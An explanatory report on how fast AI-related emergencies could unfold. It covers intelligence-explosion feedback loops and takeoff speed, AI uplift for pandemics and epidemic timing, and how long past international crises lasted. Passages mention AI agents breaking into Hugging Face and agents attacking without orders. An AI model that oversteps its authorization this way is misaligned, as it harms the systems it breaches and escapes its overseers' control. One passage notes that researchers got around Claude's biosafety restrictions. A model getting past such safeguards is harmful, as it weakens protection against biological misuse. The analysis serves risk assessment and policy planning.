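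People who expect this limit to be weak reply that researchers can already predict the behaviour of large models from very small ones. Automated researchers, they argue, would get better at this and could also look for improvements that need few experiments. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Some improvements, including the transformer design behind today's language models, help large models far more than small ones, so without more chips for training, developers could run out of ways to use their better algorithms.

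Training a leading model can also take three months or more, while in the faster example every doubling after the second takes less than three. If each gain required a new training run, a developer could finish only five runs in the 17 months. Each run would have to improve the software about 3.5-fold to keep up with the example, compared with 1.6-fold at today's pace.

Developers can get around this limit by improving a model after its main training, or giving it better tools, without starting again. More efficient training also shortens the run needed for a given level of ability, so a tenfold gain would cut a three-month run to about nine days. But a developer in a race may prefer to spend the full three months on a stronger model.

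Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how much depends on the time each pass through the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. In an example he takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on the chips they improve. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. The eleventh doubling would take less than a day, and curves like this make a takeoff of hours look natural.

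Models in which AI ability becomes infinite in a finite time work only if the generation time, meaning the time it takes to produce each new AI, shrinks towards zero. Ord proves that any lower limit on the generation time rules out this outcome, however much ability each generation adds. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but it would arrive in large jumps. A long training run therefore doesn't guarantee gradual change for people outside the lab, who might see nothing new for three months and then a far more capable model.

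Progress also depends on how quickly results can be checked. An AI agent can test a change to a program almost immediately, but testing an idea in biology may require a slow experiment. Models already learn mathematics and coding from fast, automatic feedback. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think progress is more likely to accelerate in a narrow set of skills before it accelerates generally.

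Even within AI research, parts that are hard to improve can limit overall progress. If two processes each use half the computing power and AI nearly eliminates what one of them needs, the total falls by no more than half. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automation overcomes such bottlenecks if it advances quickly enough in both software and hardware. They have no data on which research tasks will stay difficult.

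### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

AI companies have quickly automated much of their research. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the same paper, adds that by September OpenAI's systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

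These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. If 26% of the work took people no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. AI also speeds up that remaining work, so the actual speedup is probably larger. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop directly. They multiplied three quantities: how much algorithms improve with more research effort, how much models improve with better algorithms, and how much research effort rises with better models. The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. Based on existing data, the first quantity is about 1 and the second is about 6.5, measured on Epoch AI's capabilities index. For the loop to sustain itself, a model one point higher on the index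 would have to make research about 15% more productive.

The recent figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds to about 9% per point, which would give the loop a strength of about 0.56.

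Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would mean growth of only about 4% per point. But an average over 16 points hides any recent rise. If productivity had grown 1.5-fold over the first eight points and 2.7-fold over the last eight, recent growth would be 13% per point, close to the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

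A loop with a strength of 0.56 today can still have an r of 1.39 later, because the r in Chan and colleagues' model applies after AI has taken over all the research. People still do much of the research today, so a better AI model speeds it up less than it would then.

The newest estimate, from late October, does not assume full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI must become able to do more kinds of research task and also do them with less computing power. Neither improvement can replace the other, just as no number of first-year students could replace one outstanding researcher. If AI only became more efficient, the tasks it couldn't do would hold up progress, while if it only learned new tasks, developers would have to spread the same chips over more of them.

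Each kind of improvement has its own r, and both must be above 1:

| | Central estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to do more tasks | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Tadepalli varied the inputs within their ranges of uncertainty, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. That share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of these gains differ about tenfold, so better measurements from the companies could change the result a lot. The model also leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments or training, so 49% is probably too high.

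Even above the threshold, progress may not speed up much. In the simple model, with an r of 1.07, it takes about seven years to reach ten times today's pace. The software would have to improve more than a hundred-trillion-fold to get there, and some physical limit would almost certainly stop it first.

Forecasters also disagree. In August 2025, the median estimate from a group of experts was a 20% chance that effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave it 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. He works for a company that is trying to automate its research, so he sees more of the evidence but also has a stake in the answer.

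### Hours, months or years

None of these estimates supports a takeoff that starts and finishes within hours. In the faster run, the doubling time falls to a day only after 18 doublings, when the software is about 260,000 times as good as at the start. It falls to an hour after 30 doublings, when the software is about a billion times as good. By then the acceleration has lasted almost 19 months, or nearly two months if research starts ten times faster. Hours-long takeoff would be only the final part of this longer process, and would happen only if nothing had slowed the loop earlier.

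A takeoff of months is possible if r stays well above 1 and developers find ways around the limits on chips and training. It would start only once AI can do nearly all the research. Chan and colleagues note that some tentative extrapolations have AI completing research projects that take several months by mid-2028. If r is near or below 1, the change takes years. Loops that depend on new chip factories are slower because these take years to build. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that feedback loops other than the algorithmic one may take five to 20 years.

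A decisive lead would also take time to build. If a rival follows the faster run three months behind the leader, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as good as the rival's when the rival starts, and 14 times as good fourteen months later. Ord also expects self-improvement to widen the gap to a rival a few months behind. The leader would still have to turn better software into power over others, which could be quick in cyberattacks but slow for anything that needs factories or physical experiments.

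Governments might see little of this while it happened. Developers use their best models internally before releasing them, and current reporting rules either don't properly cover AI use in a company's own research or don't specify what to report. Even from inside the company, crossing the threshold would look gradual. With an r of 1.07, the doubling time would fall only from 4.5 months to about 3.9 in the first year.

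In the faster run, a government that found out after a year would have about five months before progress was ten times as fast as today. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance, such as limits on how fast capabilities may increase and ways to pause particular research in data centres.

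## A disease outbreak started with help from AI

How fast a disease spreads depends on the pathogen's biology and on how often people meet, and better software changes neither. Nobody has publicly documented an outbreak that began with help from AI. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* adds that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project or releasing a pathogen on its own. Real epidemics are therefore the best guide to how quickly such an emergency would unfold. It would have five stages:

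| Stage | What happens | What determines its length |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Someone obtains and produces a pathogen | Skill, materials and money |
| Release | The pathogen reaches the first people | The attacker's plan |
| Undetected spread | Infected people pass it on before anyone notices | Biology and human contact |
| Recognition | Doctors or laboratories realise that an outbreak has begun | Symptoms and testing |
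| Response | Officials try to stop the spread and treat the sick | Decisions, supplies and public cooperation |

AI could most clearly shorten the first stage. It might also help experts make a pathogen more contagious. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, quoted in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, expects AI to amplify existing expertise. A more contagious pathogen would spread faster, but it would still have to pass from person to person.

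### What AI adds to preparation

Determined groups have spent years preparing biological attacks. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) recounts that Seiichi Endo, a trained virologist in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, started its biological weapons programme in 1990 and was active until his arrest in 1995. The programme never caused an epidemic. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that people who want to carry out such attacks rarely have the expertise, so the fear is that AI will supply it.

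The best test of this fear so far is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models, with the developers' safety filters off, and the other half could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus.

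Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the trial found no benefit. But the result is imprecise because so few people succeeded in either group. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

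Other measures favoured AI more. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit a modest benefit or none, but make a tenfold benefit very unlikely for those models and users.

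The models often gave bad advice, which partly explains the null result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) analysed the participants' conversations and found frequent errors. It also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the null result may already be out of date. More accurate advice might not improve novices' experiments, though, and only another laboratory trial could measure whether it does.

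AI developers have been more worried than the trial alone would justify. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. In September 2026, according to Digi24, Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some of the researchers found ways around its restrictions. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments, so these cases don't prove that anyone was building a weapon.

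The trial and the developers can both be right, because the trial estimated how much AI helped an average novice, while a developer has to consider the most capable user it can't rule out. Developers also rely heavily on written tests, where AI does much better than it did in the laboratory. On a set of difficult virology questions, experts scored 22% on average and the latest models scored 55–61%, according to Hindustan Times. Novices using AI scored only 28%, which suggests that inexperienced users miss much of the information a model could give them.

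How much practical skill an attacker needs is also in dispute. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak) argues that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. But about 94% of the trial's participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even though the researchers had supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. An attacker would have to arrange all of that, but might have more time and training than the participants.

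Even if AI turns out to help attackers a great deal, it would shorten only the time officials have before the release. If it cut preparation from a year to a month, security services would have eleven fewer months to discover the plot, but the disease would spread no faster once released.

### How fast an infection spreads

Two numbers determine the early growth of an epidemic. The reproduction number, R, is how many people each infected person infects on average. The generation time is the average time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. Together they give an approximate doubling time, which fits into the general growth formula:

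T = generation time × ln 2 / ln R

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If R is 2.5 and the generation time is five days, T is 5 × 0.693 / 0.916, or about 3.8 days. One infection would grow to 1,000 after 38 days and a million after 75 if nothing slowed the spread.

| R | Generation time | Doubling time | Days to 1,000 | Days to a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 days | 19 days | 189 | 379 |
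| 1.5 | 2.5 days | 4.3 days | 43 | 85 |
| 2.5 | 5 days | 3.8 days | 38 | 75 |
| 5 | 5 days | 2.2 days | 21 | 43 |

A disease with a low R can still spread quickly if its generations are short, as the second row shows. The formula assumes that everybody infects others exactly one generation time after catching the disease. In a simple model where people are infectious immediately and recover at random times, the same R of 2.5 and five-day average generation time give a doubling time of 2.3 days. These estimates are precise enough to distinguish days from months, but not to predict the date when an outbreak will reach a million infections.

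An attacker could also skip part of the early growth by infecting many people at once. In the example, starting with 12 infections instead of one skips the first two weeks, and starting with 1,000 skips the first 38 days. Esvelt warns that a deliberate release in several places at once would leave less time than a natural outbreak, which normally begins in one place.

### The course of COVID-19

COVID-19 spread for weeks before the world knew about it. *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province* uses the virus's genetic changes and simulated epidemics to estimate that the first person in Hubei caught it around 4 November 2019. Roberts, Rossman and Jarić (2021), in *Dating first cases of COVID-19*, used a different method and put the first case at about 17 November, but could not rule out early October. The first patient described in Wuhan fell ill on 1 December, according to *No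 SARS-CoV-2 detection in the German CAPNETZ cohort of community acquired pneumonia*.

| Date | Event | Days since 4 November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2019 | First described patient falls ill | 27 |
| 31 December 2019 | The World Health Organization (WHO) learns of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan | 57 |
| 20 January 2020 | Chinese officials publicly confirm spread between people | 77 |
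| 30 January 2020 | The WHO declares an international emergency | 87 |
| 2 December 2020 | Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 394 |

The outbreak was recognized about eight weeks after the first infection, but only 30 days after the first described illness. The WHO took another 30 days to declare an emergency. At a doubling time of 3.8 days, infections grow about 240-fold in 30 days, so the delay between recognition and declaration can matter as much as the delay before recognition.

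The simple formula would give more than 1.3 million infections by 20 January if growth had started on 4 November. *Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence* counts 3,072 confirmed patients whose symptoms had begun by 19 January. That count leaves out many mild cases, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference.

Chance probably explains much of the rest. Many infected people pass a disease to nobody, while a few infect dozens, so an outbreak that begins with one person can linger at a few cases or die out. The Hubei study estimates that the virus circulated for about 37 days before the common ancestor of the surviving strains appeared. An outbreak would be less likely to start this slowly if an attacker infected many people at once.

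The first COVID-19 vaccines arrived unusually quickly for medicine but too late to stop the first waves. Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* that developing the vaccines and delivering them to a billion people took 586 days. The Omicron variant infected about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of scientists sequencing it. The United States aims to make vaccines widely available to its residents within 130 days of sequencing a new pathogen. In the worked example, infections would double 34 times in 130 days, enough to infect everyone on Earth if nothing slowed the spread.

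AI might shorten this stage too. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes a new British laboratory, the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to speed up work on vaccines and medicines and try to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. But even if AI speeds up their design, vaccines and medicines would still have to be tested, manufactured and delivered.

### The 7-1-7 target

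Health agencies measure their speed against a target called 7-1-7. The target is to detect an outbreak within seven days of the first case, notify the public health authorities within one day of detection, and complete the early response within seven days of notification (Global Health Now, 2026). In the worked example, one infection becomes 16 within those 15 days, few enough for a local team to find every patient and most of their contacts.

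Health systems often take longer than the 7-1-7 targets allow to detect, report and respond to real outbreaks. 7-1-7 Alliance's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites a study of 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019, which took a median of eight days to detect and three more to notify. In a separate review of 41 events, 54% met the detection target, 71% the notification target and 49% the response target. In August 2026, 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* found that, across 1,680 outbreaks, no health system met the target every time.

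A delay at one stage can use up all the spare time in a response. Devpolicy's *Stronger outbreak responses in the Pacific start with locally embedded knowledge* describes a 2025 whooping cough outbreak in Vanuatu. Officials took 26 days to detect it, one day to notify, which met the target, and 24 days to complete the early response. In those 51 days, a disease that doubled every 3.8 days would grow from one infection to about 11,000.

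The target is also easiest to meet when doctors know what they are looking for. A cluster of measles or Ebola stands out, but 16 people with a new disease that looks like influenza probably would not, especially if they went to different hospitals. The median of eight days is therefore a poor guide to how soon anyone would notice an unfamiliar respiratory virus.

### Wildfire and Stealth pandemics

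Esvelt, a biotechnologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of pandemic that could threaten whole societies. In a "Wildfire" pandemic, a lethal disease spreads so quickly that the workers who supply food, water and power fall ill or stay at home out of fear. In a "Stealth" pandemic, a virus with mild early symptoms or none infects most of humanity, then disables or kills people years later. They compare such a virus to HIV, which causes serious illness long after infection, except that it would spread much faster, as a respiratory virus does.

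In a Wildfire pandemic, the number of severely ill people would rise within weeks, and governments would act as soon as they saw it. Gopal and colleagues argue that fear could still spread faster than the disease, and that essential workers may refuse to go to work even while cases are falling. Their main remedy is protective equipment good enough for these workers to trust, stockpiled before the outbreak begins.

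In a Stealth pandemic, the harm would start long after it was too late to contain the virus. In the worked example, the virus would pass a billion infections after 113 days if nothing slowed its spread, while the first deaths might be years away. Like the theft of model weights, this emergency therefore has to be timed from its trigger, the release of the virus, rather than from the first harm.

Gopal and colleagues ask whether governments would take costly measures if the virus were found early, when nobody is in hospital and only scientists are alarmed. They want countries to recruit respected experts in advance who could assess such a virus within days and explain the danger to the public. Early detection would at least give researchers time to look for a treatment before infected people became ill.

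Both scenarios describe worst cases. According to the paper, such a pathogen is extremely unlikely to emerge naturally, and in 2022 Esvelt wrote that there were no credible examples of viruses likely to cause new pandemics. He knows the problem well, but he also has an interest in the remedy because he co-founded SecureBio, a non-profit that builds early-detection systems. Still, HIV spread for years before anyone recognised it, and the argument for monitoring healthy people doesn't depend on a disease that could destroy civilisation.

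### What genetic monitoring can find

Ordinary surveillance depends on people feeling ill and seeing a doctor. Testing sewage can find a virus sooner, because infected people shed it whether or not they seek treatment. Lungfish (2026), a research group that monitors wastewater, reports that in 2025 it found measles in two American states before anyone had reported a case to health authorities.

Most tests look for a particular pathogen. The Center for Health Security's *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (2026) contrasts these simpler and historically cheaper tests with metagenomic sequencing, which reads all kinds of genetic material in a sample and could reveal an unknown or engineered virus. Only sequencing would be likely to find a Stealth pathogen, since nobody would know what to test for.

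Sequencing has become faster but still takes days. SecureBio (2026) and its partners sequence wastewater from American cities in a project called CASPER. On 16 March 2026, the project told a local health agency about measles in a sample from 9 March. That seven-day turnaround was its fastest so far. SecureBio thinks it can reach five days, and eventually three with much more money. A proposed federal programme, Biothreat Radar, aims for 24 hours, according to the Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026).

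Suppose a sample reveals a new virus when 1,000 people have caught it, on day 38 of the worked example. By the time the result arrives, the number of infections has grown:

| Time from sample to warning | Infections when officials hear |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 3,600 |
| 3 days | 1,700 |
| 1 day | 1,200 |

Cutting the time from seven days to three roughly halves the size of the outbreak that officials face. But most of the delay comes before anyone takes the sample, while the virus is still too rare to find or is spreading in a place that nobody monitors.

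How common a virus must be before it can be detected depends on the virus. In one case, SecureBio found measles in the sewage of an area with more than a million people, apparently from a single patient. It had detected measles 21 times by March 2026, but it cannot say how many cases it missed. Known viruses are also easier to find than new ones. A few fragments are enough to identify measles, but a new virus may stand out only when its fragments become more common over several samples, which takes longer.

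SecureBio also tests nasal swabs from volunteers in Boston and is studying wastewater from aircraft. Aircraft samples cover the long-distance travellers who can quickly carry a new pathogen around the world (McLaren, 2026, *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*). SecureBio uses leading AI models to check suspicious sequences, which has cut human reviewers' work by about 80%.

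Someone still has to decide what a strange sequence means. The Center for Health Security quotes an interviewee who thinks the technology is ahead of public health agencies' ability to manage it. A warning that arrives in one day loses much of its value if officials spend two weeks deciding whether to believe it. The sequence might also show that someone had engineered the virus, but not whether an AI model had helped. Officials would therefore have to respond to the outbreak first and look for AI's role later.

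### Agents that do not spread between people

Anthrax and ricin can kill, but a victim does not normally infect anyone else. R is therefore effectively zero, so doubling time does not apply, and the number of victims depends on how many people come into contact with the substance.

Someone posted letters containing anthrax in the United States in September and October 2001. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The first letters were postmarked 18 September, and doctors confirmed the first case 16 days later, on 4 October. The anthrax was not spreading from person to person during that time, although a second batch of letters was still to come. Officials needed to find contaminated places and give antibiotics to people who might have inhaled spores.

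If the disease doesn't spread between people, delay mostly harms those already exposed, because treatment works best when it starts early. Delay endangers others only if the source remains dangerous or the attacker strikes again. Governments also have more time to confer, because the outbreak can't reach another country unless someone carries the material there.

This group includes the alleged ricin plot that Gomez and colleagues classed as needing no action. Police in India investigated a doctor and others who had allegedly used chatbots and AI search tools to learn about the poison, according to Digi24. If the plot had succeeded, it could have killed people within days, but it could not have caused an epidemic.

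### When containment ceases to be possible

To bring R below one, measures must prevent more than 1 − 1/R of infections, which is 60% when R is 2.5 and 80% when R is 5. If R is 2.5, halving transmission lowers it only to 1.25, and the number of infections still doubles every 15.5 days.

If stricter measures bring R down to 0.8, infections halve every 15.5 days. Reducing 1,000 infections to one then takes about five months, and reducing a million to one takes about ten. In the worked example, a government that acts 38 days late, at a million infections instead of 1,000, therefore has to keep restrictions in place for another five months, which few governments could do.

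Health workers can avoid broad restrictions while there are few enough cases to trace, but they have to isolate each patient's contacts before those contacts infect others. Esvelt expects even the best tracing systems to fail against influenza, which people often pass on about two and a half days after infection. Tracing may be unable to contain such a disease, even from the first day.

Whether health authorities can stop an outbreak depends on when patients are infectious as well as on how many cases there are. SARS, a relative of COVID-19, infected about 8,000 people in more than two dozen countries in 2002 and 2003, yet health authorities stopped it. Patients were most infectious after they had become seriously ill, so isolating them prevented most of the spread. People with COVID-19 could infect others before they felt ill, so isolating them came too late for many of their contacts.

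One country can also contain a disease for longer than the world as a whole can. China suppressed COVID-19 for nearly three years with lockdowns and mandatory testing, until the more contagious Omicron variant overwhelmed these measures. Gopal and colleagues cite this case to argue that a virus spreading in poorly prepared countries can evolve to overcome the defences of the best-prepared ones. Once an outbreak has taken hold in several countries that cannot trace it, any country that eliminates the disease has to keep it from returning, possibly until there is a vaccine.

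## How long international crises have lasted

When an outbreak crosses borders, the response can take as long as governments need to agree, and the same would be true of an AI emergency. Governments have never had to settle an AI emergency, so the closest precedents are other dangerous disputes and how long those took to settle.

The main dataset on such disputes comes from the International Crisis Behavior Project. According to the project's *Project Info*, Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld started the work in 1975, when researchers knew little about crises outside Europe, crises in weak states or how Soviet leaders made decisions. Patrick James and Kyle Beardsley run the project today. The latest edition, *Version 16*, covers 512 crises between 1918 and 2021, about five a year. It counts 1,131 crisis actors (states that were themselves in crisis), slightly more than two per crisis.

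### What counts as a crisis

Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2003), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*, set out the rules for an earlier edition. A state is in crisis when its top decision-makers believe three things:

- something threatens the state's basic values
- they have only limited time to respond
- the state is likely to become involved in military hostilities

A crisis begins on the day any state's leaders first believe this. Researchers find the date in diaries, memoirs and speeches. The trigger can be an attack, a statement or an intelligence report. In 1963, for example, a crisis began for Turkey when the president of Cyprus proposed changes to the island's constitution.

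A crisis ends when the last state involved sees the threat, the time pressure and the risk of fighting fall back towards normal. For example, a dispute between Pakistan and Afghanistan ended on 29 January 1962, when their border reopened. Duration is the number of days from the start of the crisis to its end, so one government that stays alarmed for months can make a crisis long even if the others have calmed down.

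Two of these rules matter for any comparison with AI. The definition of a crisis includes time pressure, so every crisis in the dataset, long or short, involved it. Duration is counted only from when leaders notice the threat, so it excludes any delay in detecting it.

### The distribution of durations

In *Military Coalitions and Crisis Duration* (2019), Chiba and Johnson used version 12 of the dataset to study 255 crises from 1946 to 2001 in which at least two opposing states saw themselves in crisis. The median crisis lasted 70 days. A few very long crises raised the mean to about 146 days.

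*Durations of wars* gives similar figures for wars between states since Napoleon, taken from another dataset, the Correlates of War:

| | Crises, 1946–2001 | Wars between states |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2 days | 4 days |
| Median | 70 days | 139 days |
| Mean | 146 days | 408 days |
| Longest | 1,462 days (four years) | 3,734 days (ten years) |

The four-day war was the "Football War" of 1969 between Honduras and El Salvador. *Durations of wars* (2026), a blog post by someone who says he is not a military historian, also shows how much a war's likely length depends on how long it has already lasted. Half of the wars that lasted at least 74 days went on for more than 261 days in total.

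Since the shortest crisis lasted two days, none of the 255 ended within a day. The share that ended within a week or a month can be estimated from the median and the mean. Suppose durations follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. War durations come fairly close to this shape, with somewhat thinner tails. Then:

σ² = 2 × ln(mean / median) = 2 × ln(146 / 70) = 1.47

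share ending within d days = Φ(ln(d / 70) / σ)

Here σ measures how widely the durations are spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Ended within | Estimated share of crises |
|---|---|
| A week | 3% |
| A month | 24% |
| A year | 91% |

These are estimates, not counts, but they fit the known extremes. For 255 crises, the formula predicts that one or two would last longer than 1,462 days and that probably none would end in under two days. About seven would end within a week.

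### The Cuban missile crisis

The length of a crisis doesn't show how quickly states first responded. The 2003 list of variables for whole crises includes the start, the end and the timing of any violence, but not the time of the first major response. Gartzke, Lindsay and colleagues (2022) have since turned the project's written case histories into a dataset of individual events, which researchers could use to measure response times. For now, single cases are a better guide to response times than the averages are.

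In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Applying the 2003 rules to the best-known dates gives this timeline:

| Date in 1962 | Event | Days since the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October | President Kennedy learns of the missiles | 0 |
| 22 October | Kennedy announces a naval blockade on television | 6 |
| 24 October | The blockade takes effect | 8 |
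| 26 October | The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, writes to Kennedy | 10 |
| 27 October | An American spy plane is shot down over Cuba | 11 |
| 28 October | Khrushchev announces that he will withdraw the missiles | 12 |
| 20 November | The United States lifts the blockade | 35 |

The trigger date for the Cuban missile crisis is 16 October 1962 because that is when President Kennedy recognised the threat. American analysts had identified the missile sites the day before, and the missiles had been arriving since September. The United States therefore took about a month to detect them, and that month does not count towards the length of the crisis.

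The end of the Cuban missile crisis is harder to date. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* notes that the earliest histories focused on the "Thirteen Days" up to Khrushchev's letter of 28 October. But American ships were still blockading Cuba then, which suggests that the risk of fighting had not yet returned to normal. If the crisis lasted until the blockade ended, it took 35 days, half the median for the crises that Chiba and Johnson studied.

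In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy made his first major public response six days after learning of the missiles. He and his advisers used that time to compare diplomacy, a blockade and an air strike. They could wait because the Soviet Union didn't know they had found the missiles, and because the missiles did no damage in the meantime. The same delay would have done much more harm if the threat had been growing. For example, cases of a disease that doubled every 3.8 days would have tripled in that time.

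Later decisions took hours. A timeline from Dickinson College lists three events for 27 October: the loss of the plane, a second, tougher letter from Khrushchev, and a meeting at which the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, and the Soviet ambassador discussed a secret deal involving American missiles in Turkey. Khrushchev announced the Soviet withdrawal the next day. Messages between the two leaders could take hours to arrive, which helped persuade them to set up a hotline in 1963.

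Kennedy also had to decide whether to retaliate for the plane, whose pilot had died, without knowing who had ordered the shot. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes it to Cuban soldiers, but historians now generally agree that a Soviet crew fired the missile and that its commanders in Cuba had not asked Moscow for permission. Kennedy held back, and the crisis ended peacefully, but he could as easily have read the shot as Khrushchev's answer. If AI agents carried out an attack that no government had ordered, the country attacked would also have to decide whether to retaliate without knowing who, if anyone, had ordered it.

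### The Bay of Pigs

Eighteen months earlier, the United States had supported an invasion of Cuba by Cuban exiles. Brecher and Wilkenfeld date the trigger of this crisis to 15 April 1961, when US-supplied bombers attacked military and civilian centres. The exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs on 17 April, and Cuban forces defeated them by 19 April.

The fighting ended four days after the trigger, but under the project's rules the crisis lasted until Cuba's leaders stopped expecting another attack. Cuba had no time to prevent the first harm, because the bombing that triggered the crisis was itself that harm. Its forces then had to respond to the landing within hours.

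This crisis was short because one side lost. *UN intervention and the duration of international crises* (Beardsley, 2012) separates crises that end in compromise from those that end in victory or stalemate. Only crises that end in compromise show how long governments take to reach an agreement, so averages that mix all three can make diplomacy look faster or slower than it is.

### Time to settle and time to prevent harm

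Iraq took about two days to occupy Kuwait in August 1990. Its army left almost seven months later, at the end of February 1991. The two days are the relevant period for anyone who wanted to prevent the occupation, because the seven months are how long other countries needed to reverse it.

The timing of violence is a better guide to prevention than the length of the crisis, and Brecher and Wilkenfeld record it separately. Their own examples show how much it varies:

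| When violence occurred | Example | Time from trigger to first violence |
|---|---|---|
| After the crisis began | Soviet–Chinese dispute over a railway, 1929 | 30 days |
| As the trigger | Bay of Pigs, 1961 | None |
| Before the crisis began | French defence of Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, 1954 | None, after seven years of fighting |
| Never | Israel's mobilisation against Egypt, 1973 | No violence in a crisis of more than two months |

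In 1929, diplomats had a month to prevent the first shots and failed. Israel put its forces on full alert on 10 April 1973 because it expected an Egyptian attack, and the crisis faded by late June. The Dien Bien Phu crisis differs from these two because the French had already been fighting for years when it began, which a table of durations alone would not show.

Crises also last longer when several states threaten force together. Chiba and Johnson estimate that such a military coalition adds about 284 days, four times the median length of a crisis. The partners have to agree before they can bargain with their opponent, and the opponent has to work out what each of them would accept. After the Soviet Union demanded the demilitarisation of West Berlin in 1958, the Western powers needed several rounds of talks to agree on an answer.

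A simple comparison could exaggerate this effect if states look for partners mainly in the most difficult disputes, or hide it if partners join only the easy ones. So Chiba and Johnson modelled coalition formation and crisis length together, and counted only the time after a coalition joined. The result still depends on 54 crises with coalitions, and AI emergencies might call for technical cooperation instead of joint threats. But a response that needs several governments would probably be slower than one that needs two.

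Outside powers can prolong a crisis in other ways. Brecher and Wilkenfeld have a code for cases in which a great power delayed the end of a crisis, as Britain did in 1920 by giving Greece military aid in its war with Turkey. A crisis may therefore have lasted a long time because governments were slow or had help to keep fighting, not because the danger gave them months to act.

Chiba and Johnson cite evidence that crises become more likely to turn violent the longer they last. *What Is Escalation?* (Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) used data on 475 crises to estimate whether each kind of action states took tended to shorten or lengthen a crisis. The results did not support the usual form of either of two classic theories, that threats deter an opponent and that threats provoke one. Leaders with weeks to decide therefore still lack reliable advice about which move will calm a crisis.

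The first moves in a crisis may matter more than the weeks that follow. In *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) studied the first three moves (trigger, response and counter-response) in 300 crises from 1963 to 2019. They report some indication that this early period is the most volatile, because neither side yet knows how the other will interpret its actions or where the other's red lines are.

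They also found that states are more likely to match each other's escalation or restraint when the stakes are low. In their account, leaders treat each move as a signal of the other side's strength and intentions. If an AI agent acts without orders, the victim's government may mistake its actions for such a signal and respond to them.

### AI emergencies that the dataset would miss

Most of the AI events of 2025 and 2026 would not qualify as crises under the project's rules, whose third condition is that a government expects military hostilities. As far as the public record shows, no government expected hostilities when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. States did not prepare to fight over the WannaCry worm either. Events like these would not change the durations in the dataset, however many there were.

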